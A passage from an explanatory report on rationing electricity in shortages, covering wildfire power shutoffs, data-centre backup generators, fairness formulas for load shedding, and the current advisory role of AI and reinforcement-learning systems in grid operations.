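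The value of lost load (VOLL) gives a rough test of whether the $180 million was worth spending. At the overall Texas value of $35,685 per MWh, Campbell would have had to prevent about 5,000 MWh of unserved energy to justify the cost. That is about three and a half hours of shortage in which the plant's full 1,420 MW was needed. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the plant has prevented any outages. Spare capacity can be worth paying for even in a year when it isn't needed, but only if the chance of needing it was high enough, and Michigan's regulator and MISO had already judged that the replacements would be sufficient.

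### Backup generators at data centres

Many data centres have diesel generators that start when the grid fails. In January 2026 Wright told grid operators that he would issue orders to use such generators in emergencies, and seven operators obtained orders around Winter Storm Fern. PJM applied again in May, when a heatwave arrived while many plants were closed for maintenance. It expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak.

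The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct data centres and other large sites to run their generators as a last resort before it disconnected ordinary customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres, waterworks, gas pipelines and similar sites were exempt. The companies still had to keep environmental records as far as feasible, and PJM had to report within a day which generators it had used.

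These orders move pollution from a power station's tall chimney to many low exhausts, often near homes. It is uncertain how often this has happened. The American Public Power Association (2026) states that backup generation was used in Florida in February, but some of those orders covered generators within municipal utilities' own areas. The Congressional Research Service calls the extent of use unclear.

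### Cutting power to prevent fires

A line that falls or touches a branch in a dry wind can start a fire within seconds. California's utilities may therefore make a preventive shutoff, which the state calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff. The utility decides on its own, usually a day or more ahead, using forecasts of wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation. In simplified form, it should shut off a line when

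chance of a destructive fire × loss from the fire > customers cut off × loss per customer

Suppose a line serves 10,000 customers, a fire would cause $1 billion of damage, and each customer would lose $100 from a shutoff. The shutoff would cost $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fire is above 0.1%. Now suppose one person dies for every 100,000 customers cut off. The US transport department valued preventing a death at $13.7 million in 2024, which adds $137 to the cost per customer and raises the threshold to about 0.24%. A utility can't estimate these numbers well, because destructive fires are rare and deaths during shutoffs are hard to attribute.

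Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) entered bankruptcy in January 2019 with potential fire liabilities of about $30 billion. On 9 October it began cutting off about 735,000 customers across northern and central California, and its website crashed as people tried to find out whether they were affected. A larger shutoff later that month cut off nearly a million. In three shutoffs that autumn, PG&E gave no advance warning to about 50,000 customers, as well as about 1,100 who had registered a medical need. One man who relied on oxygen died within minutes of losing power, though an autopsy attributed his death to heart disease.

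Michael Wara, a Stanford researcher, estimated that the first shutoff could cost customers as much as $2.5 billion, or about $3,400 each. PG&E gave households a credit of $100. After the shutoff, its inspectors found more than 100 places where the wind had damaged lines or created other hazards. Some of these might have started fires if the lines had been live, but nobody can tell how many, or how far the fires would have spread.

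PG&E also had a financial reason to prefer shutoffs. Under California law, a utility can be liable for a fire its equipment causes even if it wasn't negligent, while customers generally bear their own losses from a shutoff. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that customers couldn't sue PG&E over the 2019 shutoffs, even if poor maintenance had made them necessary.

The California Public Utilities Commission has tried to correct this imbalance. Its rules make a shutoff the last resort and require utilities to warn customers a day or two ahead where possible, open centres where people can charge devices, and normally restore power within 24 hours of the dangerous weather ending. In 2021 the commission found that utilities had not properly weighed the harm to customers from the 2019 shutoffs, and it barred them from recovering revenue lost in future shutoffs until they improved. It also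 penalised PG&E $106 million, most of which the company had already paid as bill credits. Since December 2022 it has required utilities to express deaths, lost power and financial damage in dollars when they assess risks, instead of using their own weighted scores.

### Fires from lines that stayed live

In November 2018, PG&E warned customers near the town of Paradise of a possible shutoff, then decided that the weather didn't justify one. A worn hook on a transmission line broke, and the resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people. A shutoff would not have covered that line, because the programme was then limited to lower voltages. Valued at $13.7 million each, the deaths alone come to nearly $1.2 billion.

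A partial shutoff can leave a live line that starts a fire. In October 2019 PG&E cut off the local distribution lines in part of Sonoma County but left a transmission line live, and a broken cable on it started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. Southern California Edison also left transmission lines live near Altadena in January 2025 when it shut off some local circuits. The Eaton Fire killed 19 people there, and the federal government sued the company that September, alleging that its equipment had started the fire.

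Utilities tolerate more wind on transmission lines because the towers are stronger and because switching off one line can black out towns far from the danger or overload the remaining lines. But a fire started by a transmission line is no less destructive, so the higher limit is reasonable only if the risk of failure is low enough to offset the damage such a fire would cause.

Hawaiian Electric had no preventive shutoff programme when strong winds reached Maui in August 2023. Investigators found that a broken line started a fire in Lahaina when it was re-energised, and that the fire flared up again that afternoon after firefighters had left. The fire killed 102 people. The company introduced preventive shutoffs the following year. A missed shutoff is obvious after a disaster like this, but an unnecessary one may never be recognised. Utilities that learn only from disasters will therefore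 tend to shut off power too much.

### Cutting large customers before homes

A dispatch program that used the Texas survey's values would cut off homes before larger businesses. The state legislature has reversed that order for some of the largest new customers. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires large sites that connect to the transmission grid after 31 December 2025 to have equipment that lets their network company disconnect them remotely during load shedding. The requirement generally applies to sites with a demand of at least 75 MW, though the Public Utility Commission can set a lower threshold.

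ERCOT can also act before load shedding starts. Once other market reserves have run out, it can require a large site to reduce consumption or use its backup generators, if those generators can cover at least half the site's demand. A separate voluntary programme pays large customers to cut demand with a day's notice. The disconnection rule exempts critical industrial and gas sites, as well as any site that connected before the deadline. A 74 MW data centre falls below the threshold, which gives developers a reason to build just under it.

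The law mostly protects households from the extra shortage that new data centres would cause. Suppose ten data centres of 500 MW each raise a shortage from 15,000 MW to 20,000 MW. If network companies share the whole shortage among the roughly 31,700 MW of feeders they can switch off, each feeder is off 63% of the time. Disconnecting the data centres first lowers this to 47%, which is what customers would have faced without the data centres.

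PJM has considered a similar order of cuts. In 2025 it proposed a class of new large customers with no guarantee of supply in a shortage, but dropped the compulsory version after the industry objected. In January 2026 its board announced that new large customers would have to bring their own generation or accept earlier cuts. The federal orders on backup generators already have much the same effect during an emergency. In its May application, PJM said it wanted data centres to switch to their own power so that it could avoid cutting off homes.

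Data-centre companies argue that they pay for reliable service like everyone else and that singling them out is discriminatory. A commercial data centre may hold hospital records or run payment systems, so the people who lose service can be far away and hard to identify. Britain's code therefore lets data centres that support essential services apply for protection. Backup generators have limits, since owners bought them for rare failures and permits restrict how long they can run.

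Disconnecting a large site also carries a technical risk. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power within moments of a fault on a transmission line. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, and operators had to act to bring voltage back down. A planned reduction over several minutes avoids this problem, which is a good reason to give data centres notice before a shortage becomes critical.

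The strongest reply to the industry is that flexible sites could connect sooner. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could accommodate about 76,000 MW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25%. Google has signed agreements to reduce some of its computing when the grid is short of power. Such cuts suit work that can wait, such as training a model, better than services people are using at that moment.

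### Exchange rates between unlike harms

Suppose a grid is short by 300 MW for four hours. The operator can disconnect about 150,000 homes or tell a data centre to run its diesel generators. Many large American backup generators meet a standard that allows 6.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides and unburnt hydrocarbons per MWh, so generating the missing 1,200 MWh would emit up to 7.7 tonnes. At the Texas value for a four-hour cut, the disconnected households would lose about $2.4 million. Running the generators is the better choice unless each tonne does more than about $319,000 of damage, and the true figure is probably much lower.

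That threshold is an exchange rate, meaning the amount of one harm that someone will accept to avoid a unit of another. The other decisions have one too:

| Decision | Harm accepted | Harm avoided | Exchange rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run diesel generators | 7.7 tonnes of pollution | 1,200 MWh of cuts to homes | About $319,000 per tonne |
| Shut off a line for fire safety | 10,000 customers without power | A 0.1% chance of a $1 billion fire | $100 per customer |
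| Cut a data centre before homes | 1 MWh lost by the data centre | 1 MWh lost by homes | The two losses count equally |

The first row also shows why a brief order in a heatwave is easier to justify than one that keeps a coal plant open for 18 months. If the generators don't prevent any power cuts, running them is the wrong choice even at a very low price on pollution.

A dispatch program needs such a rate even if nobody has chosen one. The two-line problem at the start can include pollution with one more term:

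minimise 60 × *g* + 10,000 × *a* + 10,000 × *b* + *p* × *s*

*s* is the number of tonnes emitted and *p* is the program's price per tonne. Leaving out the last term sets *p* at zero. A permit limit in effect sets *p* at zero up to the limit and at infinity above it, and neither value is an estimate of the harm to people's lungs. A section 202(c) order can return *p* to zero above the limit for as long as the order lasts.

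Fire risk usually enters the program as a list of available lines. The program counts no penalty for the fire a live line might start, and it leaves out lines that the utility has shut off. The trade-off between fire risk and lost power therefore depends on the wind speed at which staff take a line off the list. A company could instead give each line a penalty based on its fire risk, as some researchers propose, but it would then have to write down how many hours without power it considers as bad as a burned house. Even then, a single penalty rate for exhaust would treat a tonne the same way whether it drifted over a school or open water.

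## Can fairness be written into the controller's instructions?

A dispatch program can follow a fairness rule if someone writes the rule as a quantity to minimise or as a limit that every solution must satisfy. Researchers have written several such rules and tested them on model grids, where some added very little load shedding. But the rules are based on different ideas of what people are owed, so a plan that is fair under one rule can look unfair under another.

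### Equal shares, need and least total loss

Most control software is designed to cut off as little power in total as possible. It treats every megawatt alike, so it will leave one district dark all day if that saves a single megawatt elsewhere. Sharing cuts equally, the principle behind the British rota, prevents this but results in a larger total loss. Neither principle accounts for how badly a power cut affects people. A third principle does this by giving priority to whoever is worst off, but applying it requires the most information. "Worst off" could mean the people who have lost the most power, those with the least money, or those in most danger without electricity, and these are often different people.

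An operator could also avoid comparing customers, either by drawing lots or by letting them pay for a better place in the queue.

### Lotteries

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome asked when fairness requires a random choice. The answer depends on claims, which are reasons for giving someone a good that are also duties owed to that person. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness in this theory means treating equal claims equally, but it doesn't require meeting anyone's claim.

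Suppose two clinics have equal claims and there is only enough power for one. Choosing one without a lottery is unfair to the other. Cutting off both is perfectly fair, but it wastes the power. Tossing a coin is less fair than cutting off both, because one clinic still loses, but fairer than simply choosing, because both had the same chance. A lottery is therefore worth holding when the benefit of using the power outweighs the unfairness of the result.

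Electricity can be shared over time, so a rota is usually better than a lottery. Suppose ten districts face five shortages, each of which requires cutting off one district. If the operator draws lots each time, there is about a 70% chance that some district is cut off at least twice. A rota cuts off five districts once each and starts with the other five next time. Lotteries are more useful when taking turns can't equalize the burden, such as when choosing where a rota starts or who goes without power in an emergency too severe for rotation. In Texas in 2021, for example, the feeders that were off when rotation stopped stayed off.

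Broome holds that when people's claims are unequal, they should receive goods in proportion to the strength of those claims. In a lottery for power, a patient on a ventilator would get more tickets than a neighbour. Someone would then have to decide how many more, and a patient who may die without power could reasonably reject anything less than a guaranteed supply.

### Paying for a place in the queue

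Under priority service, a utility sells contracts at different prices and, in a shortage, cuts off the customers with the cheapest contracts first. Suppose a town has enough power for only half its households. Half the households would lose $10 each from a power cut, and the other half would lose $2 each. If a lottery decides who is cut off, households in the first group lose $5 each on average, and those in the second lose $1.

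Now suppose the utility sells guaranteed supply for $6. Households with $10 at stake buy it, because they would otherwise be cut off, and the rest don't. The average loss from the power cut falls from $3 per household to $1. If the utility shares the revenue equally, every household receives $3. Each household in the first group then loses $3 instead of $5, and each in the second gains $1 instead of losing $1. Chao and Wilson (1987) showed in *Priority Service* that such a scheme makes customers better off than random rationing if the utility refunds the excess revenue equally, and that a few classes of service are enough to achieve most of the gain.

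If the utility keeps the money instead of refunding it, the first group pays $6 to avoid an average loss of $5, and the second group loses $2 instead of $1, so both groups are worse off than under the lottery. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023) finds that this can happen when the seller is a monopoly, as the owner of a local network usually is.

Customers also have to know in advance how much they will need power. *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (Wilson, 1989) found that ranking customers by contract captures most of the benefit of hour-by-hour pricing if their preferences are stable. But a couple who choose the cheapest contract in spring may have a newborn baby by winter and need power more. Willingness to pay also depends on income, as it does in surveys of the value of lost load (VOLL). The refund compensates a poor household for being cut off first, but it doesn't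 make a power cut safer for a patient whose family chose the cheaper contract because they needed the money for rent.

### Why authorities avoid ranking people openly

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt distinguish between deciding how much of a scarce good to provide and deciding who gets it. When lives depend on the good, openly choosing a principle for who gets it means admitting that some people have priority over others, which conflicts with the belief that every life matters equally. They argue that societies therefore favour methods that obscure the choice, such as committees that give no reasons, and change methods when people recognise the choice behind the current one.

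For electricity, a reliability standard largely determines how much to provide, and a list of feeders determines who gets it. Describing the list as an engineering matter hides the choice about who gets power. That choice is harder to hide in a fairness formula, because anyone with access to the program can read the weights.

Calabresi and Bobbitt took the benefits of concealment seriously, because a published ranking can humiliate the people at the bottom. But concealment keeps people from finding mistakes and bias. After the Texas outages, outsiders couldn't check whether the companies had shared the cuts fairly. A utility can avoid much of the humiliation by publishing a rule for areas instead of a ranking of individuals, such as a limit on how much power cuts may differ between areas.

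### The principles as formulas

Suppose a transmission line is overloaded and the operator needs to take 60 MW off it. Areas A and B each draw 100 MW. Each megawatt cut in A takes 1 MW off the line. Half of B's power arrives by another route, so each megawatt cut there gives only 0.5 MW of relief. If *a* and *b* are the cuts in megawatts, any acceptable plan has to satisfy

*a* + 0.5*b* = 60

The smallest total cut is 60 MW, all of it in A. Equal cuts have to be 40 MW each, because the cut in A provides 40 MW of the 60 MW needed and the cut in B provides only 20 MW. The total is then 80 MW, which is 20 MW more than the minimum.

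A max-min rule makes the worst-off area as well off as possible. In this example, that also means cutting 40 MW in each area. But if a storm has already blacked out one area, strict equality would require blacking out the other too, while max-min would leave its power on because cutting it would help nobody.

Alpha-fairness covers the range between least total loss and max-min. If *u* is the power each area still receives, the program should

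maximise (*u*<sub>A</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + *u*<sub>B</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) ÷ (1 − α)

When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the program maximises the sum of the logarithms instead. A higher α gives more value to an extra megawatt in the area that has less. Restoring 1 MW to A means cutting 2 MW from B, so in the best plan a megawatt in A must be worth twice as much as one in B. This gives *u*<sub>B</sub> = 2<sup>1/α</sup> × *u*<sub>A</sub>, as long as B doesn't receive more than it uses.

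The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure inequality in power cuts. For two areas, it is the difference between their cuts divided by the sum of the two cuts. It is 0 when the cuts are equal and 1 when one area takes the whole cut. A program can minimise the total cut while keeping the coefficient below a limit.

| Rule | Cut in A (MW) | Cut in B (MW) | Total (MW) |
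|---|---|---|---|
| Least total cut (α = 0) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1 | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 47.3 | 25.4 | 72.7 |
| Gini coefficient of at most 0.2 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Equal cuts, or max-min | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Any setting of α below about 0.76 leaves all the cuts in A, so an official who raised it from 0 to 0.7 would have changed nothing.

The relative loss of efficiency from equality, which researchers call the price of fairness, also depends on what the loss is measured against. The 20 MW is 33% of the smallest possible cut. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the price as a share of the benefit under the most efficient plan. If that benefit is the 140 MW that customers still receive, the same 20 MW is only 14%.

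### Programs that limit inequality

In *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) added a limit on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to a load-shedding program. They tested it on a standard model grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They doubled demand to 518 MW and removed the largest generator, leaving 440 MW of capacity, so the program had to cut at least 78 MW.

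Without a strict limit, the program concentrated the cuts on three buses, one of which lost almost all its power. Tightening the limit to 0.05 spread the cuts across the grid, adding 1.03 MW of load shedding and raising the total cost by 1.27%. These increases were much smaller than in the two-area example, probably because the shortage was mainly of generation. In that case, a megawatt cut anywhere gives nearly the same relief, so the program can spread the cuts without adding many more. The location of a cut matters much more when the problem is an overloaded line.

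A more demanding test, with damaged lines, appears in Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), *Fairly Extreme*. They used a version of the same 14-bus grid and simulated 9,765 combinations of five broken lines. They also devised their own limit, called ε-fairness. If *d* is the cut at each of *n* places, the plan must satisfy

(1 − ε + ε√*n*) × √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>²) ≤ *d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>

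The sum on the right equals the square root on the left when one place takes the whole cut, and is √*n* times as large when all the cuts are equal. Setting ε to 0 therefore allows any plan, and setting it to 1 requires equal cuts.

Every scenario had a solution with ε at 0.5, but 1,715 had none at 0.9, and only 634 had one with perfect equality. Where a solution existed at 0.9, the total cut was as much as five times the minimum. Like the limits in Australia's dispatch program, the fairness limit needs a penalty for breaking it, so that the program always returns an answer. Someone then has to decide how many extra megawatts of cuts to accept to reduce inequality.

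Sundar and colleagues also showed that priority weights don't make the cuts more equal. Doubling the weight on two loads moved some of their cuts to other loads, but the average Gini coefficient fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. Weights and a fairness limit worked better together. With ε at 0.6, adding the weights lowered the two loads' share of all cuts from 17.9% to 2.5%.

Raising ε reliably makes the cuts more even. The same team's *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) confirmed this with a separate measure of equality. A common alternative, which raises each cut to a power before adding them up, failed the same test in 7,087 of 9,756 scenarios.

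The numbers are still hard to interpret. The plan that cuts 45 MW in A and 30 MW in B has a Gini coefficient of 0.2 and an ε of about 0.93, and alpha-fairness produces it when α is about 2.9. To understand a setting, a regulator would have to see the cuts it produced.

### Equal megawatts or equal percentages

The two programs also define equality differently. Sundar and colleagues compare the megawatts cut at each place, while Fang and colleagues compare the percentage of demand cut. On Fang and colleagues' grid, the largest bus draws 188.4 MW and the smallest 7 MW. Splitting the 78 MW shortage by percentage cuts each bus by about 15%, so the largest loses 28 MW and the smallest 1 MW. Splitting it into equal megawatts would take about 7.1 MW from each of the 11 buses with customers, which is more than the smallest one uses.

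Percentage cuts seem better suited to places of different sizes, but they depend on the baseline. Suppose two districts each normally use 100 MW, and one saves 20 MW after a public appeal. If the operator then cuts both by 10% of current demand, the first district gets 72 MW and the second gets 90 MW. Measured against normal demand, the first has given up 28% and the second 10%. Using normal demand as the baseline would give the first district credit for its savings, but would also reward a district that had always been wasteful.

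### Memory and needless cuts

Fairness also depends on how far back a program looks. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, designed a program that chooses each day which lines to shut off for fire safety and keeps a record of who has already lost power. Its objective, in simplified form, is

minimise β × share of demand cut + (1 − β) × unfairness

The program mostly minimises the total cut when β is close to 1 and unfairness when β is close to 0. A separate limit keeps fire risk within 5% of the level in the plan that ignores fairness. The researchers tested the program on a 73-bus model grid set in the south-western United States, using fire forecasts and Californian demand data for ten days in June 2021.

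With fairness left out, the program cut 13.7% of demand. One measure of unfairness gives more weight to new cuts at places that have already lost a lot of power. With this measure and β set to 0.75, the cuts were spread much more evenly, and the total rose by only one percentage point, to 14.7%.

Another measure was the gap between the places that had lost the most and the least power. With β at 0.25, the program cut 43.7% of demand, probably because it narrowed the gap by cutting off customers it could have supplied. This is the same problem as cutting off both clinics. The result may be fairer by Broome's definition, but hardly anyone would choose it. Designers can avoid such results by letting a cut improve a plan's score only if the cut helps someone else.

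This program reduces the weight of each recorded power cut by 10% a day, so a cut loses half its weight in about a week. That may be reasonable within a fire season, but a district that lost power repeatedly last autumn would get no credit for those cuts by the summer.

A controller that takes past cuts into account can share them fairly while cutting less power overall. Suppose cuts in A work twice as well in one emergency and cuts in B work twice as well in the next. Requiring equal cuts each time means cutting 80 MW in each emergency, or 160 MW in total. Cutting 60 MW from A the first time and 60 MW from B the second is just as equal over the two emergencies, but the total is only 120 MW. However, nobody can be sure that the second emergency will be one that allows the cuts to be evened out this way.

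### A solver that runs in milliseconds

Calculating a fair plan can take too long for an emergency. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, tried to solve this problem on a 73-bus model grid. Their program limits, among other things, how much more than the average any place may lose and how far two places may differ. An ordinary solver took about six seconds to find the best plan.

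Only some of the limits restrict any given solution. If these can be identified in advance, the program can ignore the rest and solve a set of simple equations. The researchers solved 2,500 cases with different levels of demand and trained a neural network to predict which limits would matter. For limits that mattered in some cases but not others, its predictions were right 99.46% of the time. Solving the equations then took about 0.3 milliseconds, about 20,000 times faster, not counting the time needed for the prediction.

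The researchers varied demand at only two buses, and only seven patterns of limits appeared. A storm that breaks several lines could produce patterns that weren't in the network's training data. If the network wrongly predicts that a limit doesn't matter, the resulting plan could violate that limit, so an operator would need to check the plan before using it.

The program also uses five social characteristics of each area, including disability, minority status and housing type. Zhou and colleagues intended these to make the cuts independent of each characteristic. For each one, the program multiplies every area's percentage cut by the area's score for that characteristic, adds up the results and keeps the total below a limit. If two areas of equal demand score 0.8 and 0.2 for disability, cutting both by 10% gives a total of 0.10, while cutting only the second, by 20%, gives 0.04. The rule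 therefore favours moving cuts to places with fewer disabled people. This gives priority to need, which many people would support, but it is a different principle from ignoring the characteristic. The neural network made the calculation faster, but people still set each of these limits by hand.

### Fair between places or between people

A plan that is perfectly fair between buses can be very unequal between households. Suppose every bus loses 15% of its power, so the Gini coefficient between buses is zero. The network company makes the cut by switching off 15% of the feeders at each bus. If the same feeders stay off throughout, some households lose all their power and the rest lose none. If all households use equal amounts of power, the Gini coefficient between them is about 0.85.

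Controlling individual homes would help. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (2026) treats rationing as a packing problem, in which households must fit into groups that the available supply can serve. Suppose three homes need 2 kilowatts each and only 4 kilowatts are available. If each home belongs to one group, two homes take turns with the third, and everyone has power half the time. If each home belongs to two groups, the three possible pairs take turns, and everyone has power two-thirds of the time.

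The paper's experiments used 13 weeks of hourly electricity demand from 367 Nigerian households. The paper treats equal connection time and equal supply as separate goals, because a household with an air conditioner uses far more electricity in an hour than one with a few lamps.

### A test with census data

Most of these tests leave out who lives at each bus. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2025) is an exception, because it combines a synthetic Texas grid with real census data. The researchers simulated fire-safety shutoffs over five days in June 2021, then used a program to choose which lines to bury with $1 billion, since a buried line can't start a fire and so can stay on.

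The Biden administration set a goal that 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments should reach disadvantaged communities. The researchers tested this goal as a rule, using two official indices that label census tracts as vulnerable. They also tested a max-min rule that minimises the percentage of power lost by the worst-off racial or ethnic group.

| Plan | Power lost, all residents | Power lost, Indigenous residents | Ratio |
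|---|---|---|---|
| Bury nothing | 1.22% | 2.52% | 2.1 |
| Least total loss | 0.33% | 0.97% | 2.9 |
| 40% of the money to vulnerable tracts | 0.35% | 1.07% | 3.1 |
| 40% of the reduction in cuts to vulnerable tracts | 0.37% | 0.88% | 2.4 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 0.49% | 0.75% | 1.5 |

The third row uses the index that the federal government created for its 40% goal, and the fourth uses an older index from its public health agency.

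Three reasonable measures rank these plans differently. The second plan is best by total loss, while the last is best by the loss of the worst-off group. Burying nothing is fairer than spending $1 billion to minimise total loss when measured by the ratio of that group's loss to everyone's, even though Indigenous residents lose 2.6 times as much power if the state buries nothing. Like the gap in the fire-safety program, the ratio can improve when everyone is worse off, so it is a poor target on its own.

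The 40% rule was meant to protect disadvantaged people, but in three of its four versions Indigenous residents lost more power than under the plan that ignored fairness. Pollack and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call the "curse of aggregation". Indigenous Texans are less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where their share is highest, so a tract's average largely reflects their neighbours. The indices also missed many of the areas with the greatest fire risk. The rule did direct more money per person to Indigenous residents, but burying lines near them was expensive and restored little power.

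Protecting the worst-off group worked better for Indigenous residents but raised everyone else's losses more than necessary. When the researchers added a version of the 40% rule to the same objective, Indigenous residents still lost 0.75%, but the overall loss fell from 0.49% to 0.45% and every other group lost less. The two plans tie under a max-min rule because it depends only on the worst-off group's loss. A better version would break such ties by choosing the plan with the smallest total loss.

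### The list of groups and the data behind it

A rule that protects the worst-off group applies only to the groups listed in the program. Pollack and colleagues used five racial and ethnic groups because income made little difference in their simulations. A list of age groups, or of people with and without medical equipment at home, could have produced a different plan.

Their calculation also assumes that everyone at a bus shares its losses in proportion. If losses differ between feeders within an area, as they may have in Texas in 2021, the results won't show it.

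The principles require very different amounts of personal information. A network company needs only meter readings to share cuts equally. Protecting a racial group requires population figures for each area, which the census publishes without identifying anyone. Protecting patients requires an up-to-date record of where they live, so the principle that many people would find most convincing is also the most intrusive.

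### Combining the principles

A program can apply several principles in order. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) does this for repairs after a disaster. The program first uses alpha-fairness to make a plan that spreads service evenly. It then looks for a second plan that reduces the worst shortfall, giving more weight to shortfalls in vulnerable communities. Every area must keep at least a set fraction of the service it had under the first plan, and the total cost can't exceed a limit.

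On a 33-bus model grid, some of these second plans did as well as possible for both the worst-served area and the most vulnerable one, and served more load than the first plan. Raising α from a moderate to a stricter setting also sometimes increased the load served, because the formula compares the fraction of demand that each area receives, not the number of megawatts. Fairness and efficiency don't always conflict, so operators should calculate the trade-off for their own grid instead of assuming one.

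The test also showed that dividing up power differently cannot help everyone. If a broken line has isolated an area with no supply of its own, its residents have no power however the program shares the remaining electricity, and only an earlier repair would help them.

A formula, like a published rota, applies the same rule to every district once someone has chosen the measure and its settings. It also lets people see what is given up for fairness, and auditors can rerun the calculation afterwards. But the choice of measure and settings needs a separate justification. In their review of local networks, De Carvalho and colleagues found no systematic reasoning behind the choice of measures and no clear basis for setting α or ε. Mao and colleagues used illustrative vulnerability scores, so a utility using their program would need real ones. It would also have to decide how much service other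 areas could lose to help the highest-scoring places.

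## What do automated and AI systems decide on grids today?

Automated equipment already cuts off and reconnects customers without anyone's approval, but it mostly follows rules that engineers wrote. The machine-learning systems in daily use on grids mainly forecast demand or advise staff. An AI operator is a system based on machine learning or a language model that chooses or carries out control actions. Such systems are still mostly research projects tested in simulators. Researchers usually reward them for keeping the grid running or for reducing the total amount of power cut off, and seldom give them a reason to treat one customer differently from another.

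### What acts without approval

| System | What it decides | Approval each time |
|---|---|---|
| Underfrequency relays | Which feeders to drop as frequency falls | None |
| Market dispatch software | How much each plant produces, and which limits give way in a shortage | Usually none, though staff can intervene |
| Automatic fault isolation | Which parts of a damaged feeder get power back at once | Usually none |
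| AI forecasts | How much demand, wind and sun other programs should expect | Usually none, but a forecast operates no switches |
| Language-model assistants | What staff see first, and what the software recommends | Staff decide |

Dispatch software uses conventional optimisation. Australia's program calculates new targets for power stations every five minutes. That is too often for people to debate each result, so they make their judgements when they set the program's penalties.

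Automatic fault isolation works on local lines, called feeders. When a tree falls on a feeder, a breaker at the substation opens and everyone on the feeder loses power. Suppose the feeder has three sections of 400 customers each and the tree hits the middle one. Switches open on both sides of the damage and the breaker closes again, so the first 400 customers have power back within about a minute. If a neighbouring feeder has spare capacity, another switch connects the last 400 to it. The 400 in the middle wait for a repair crew.

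The neighbouring feeder may have room for only one of two healthy sections, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. If the rule is to reconnect the larger section, someone has decided in advance to put the most customers first. The utility also decides who can benefit at all when it chooses which feeders get the switches.

### Forecasts and the cost of being wrong

Most of the AI tools that energy companies had piloted or deployed by mid-2025 were for forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*.

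Training a forecasting model requires a decision about which errors are worse. A common method squares each error and minimises the average, so a demand forecast 500 MW too high counts the same as one 500 MW too low. For customers, though, the first error leaves some plants running unnecessarily, while the second may leave the operator short of power on a cold evening. If being short costs nine times as much per megawatt as having too much, the operator should plan for a level that it expects demand to exceed only one time in ten. Staff can set up a model to forecast that level. Otherwise, they have to add the margin afterwards, as they do when they hold reserves.

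### Assistants in the control room

California's grid operator, CAISO, has one of the best-documented language-model systems. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot with the software company OATI to help coordinate planned maintenance. Owners of power plants and lines must send a request before taking equipment out of service, and staff check whether the grid can manage without it. In this work, an "outage" usually means that equipment is out of service, not that customers have lost power.

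Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 700 new requests arrive each day from across much of the western United States, about 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. The Genie system now analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. It compares them with past outages, searches the notes for keywords and flags anything unusual before the reviewers start work. Some of its components are "autonomous" only in the sense that an event can trigger an analysis without a person asking for one. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

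Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells Genie, reports the time saved but not how often the system misses a dangerous request. The miss rate matters because flagging a request is itself a decision. If Genie flags 20 requests out of 500, reviewers will spend more time on those 20, and a mistake in an unflagged request may get less scrutiny than it did when people read everything. In September 2026, New York's regulators announced an audit of utilities' use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

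American national laboratories are building similar advisers. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system that lets operators request studies in plain language, for example of which equipment a hurricane might damage and how the failures would spread. Language models coordinate the work, but conventional tools calculate the numbers, and the software verifies them before the operator sees them. Argonne has tested the system on standard model grids. eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also supports operators instead of replacing them. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from NLR (formerly NREL), proposes using eGridGPT to sort through up to 1,000 alarms an hour.

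Developers have good reasons for keeping language models in an advisory role. At the industry panel that Khuhro summarises, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that the models invent categories of data and sometimes fail to follow instructions. As of late 2026, the public accounts from CAISO's vendor and the laboratories describe no language model that opens a switch or disconnects a customer without a person's approval.

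### Learning to keep a simulated grid running

Researchers have gone much further in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose actions that earn more. Many researchers train agents in Grid2Op, a simulator used in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, held every year from 2019 to 2023. The agents mostly keep lines from overloading by changing how the lines connect at substations, which costs less than paying power stations to change their output.

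In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Their grid had 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators, and a full run lasted 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. An agent that did nothing survived 847 steps on average, while the best trained agent survived 7,937, or 98.43% of the run.

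The researchers compared six rewards. Four of them show how much the choice matters:

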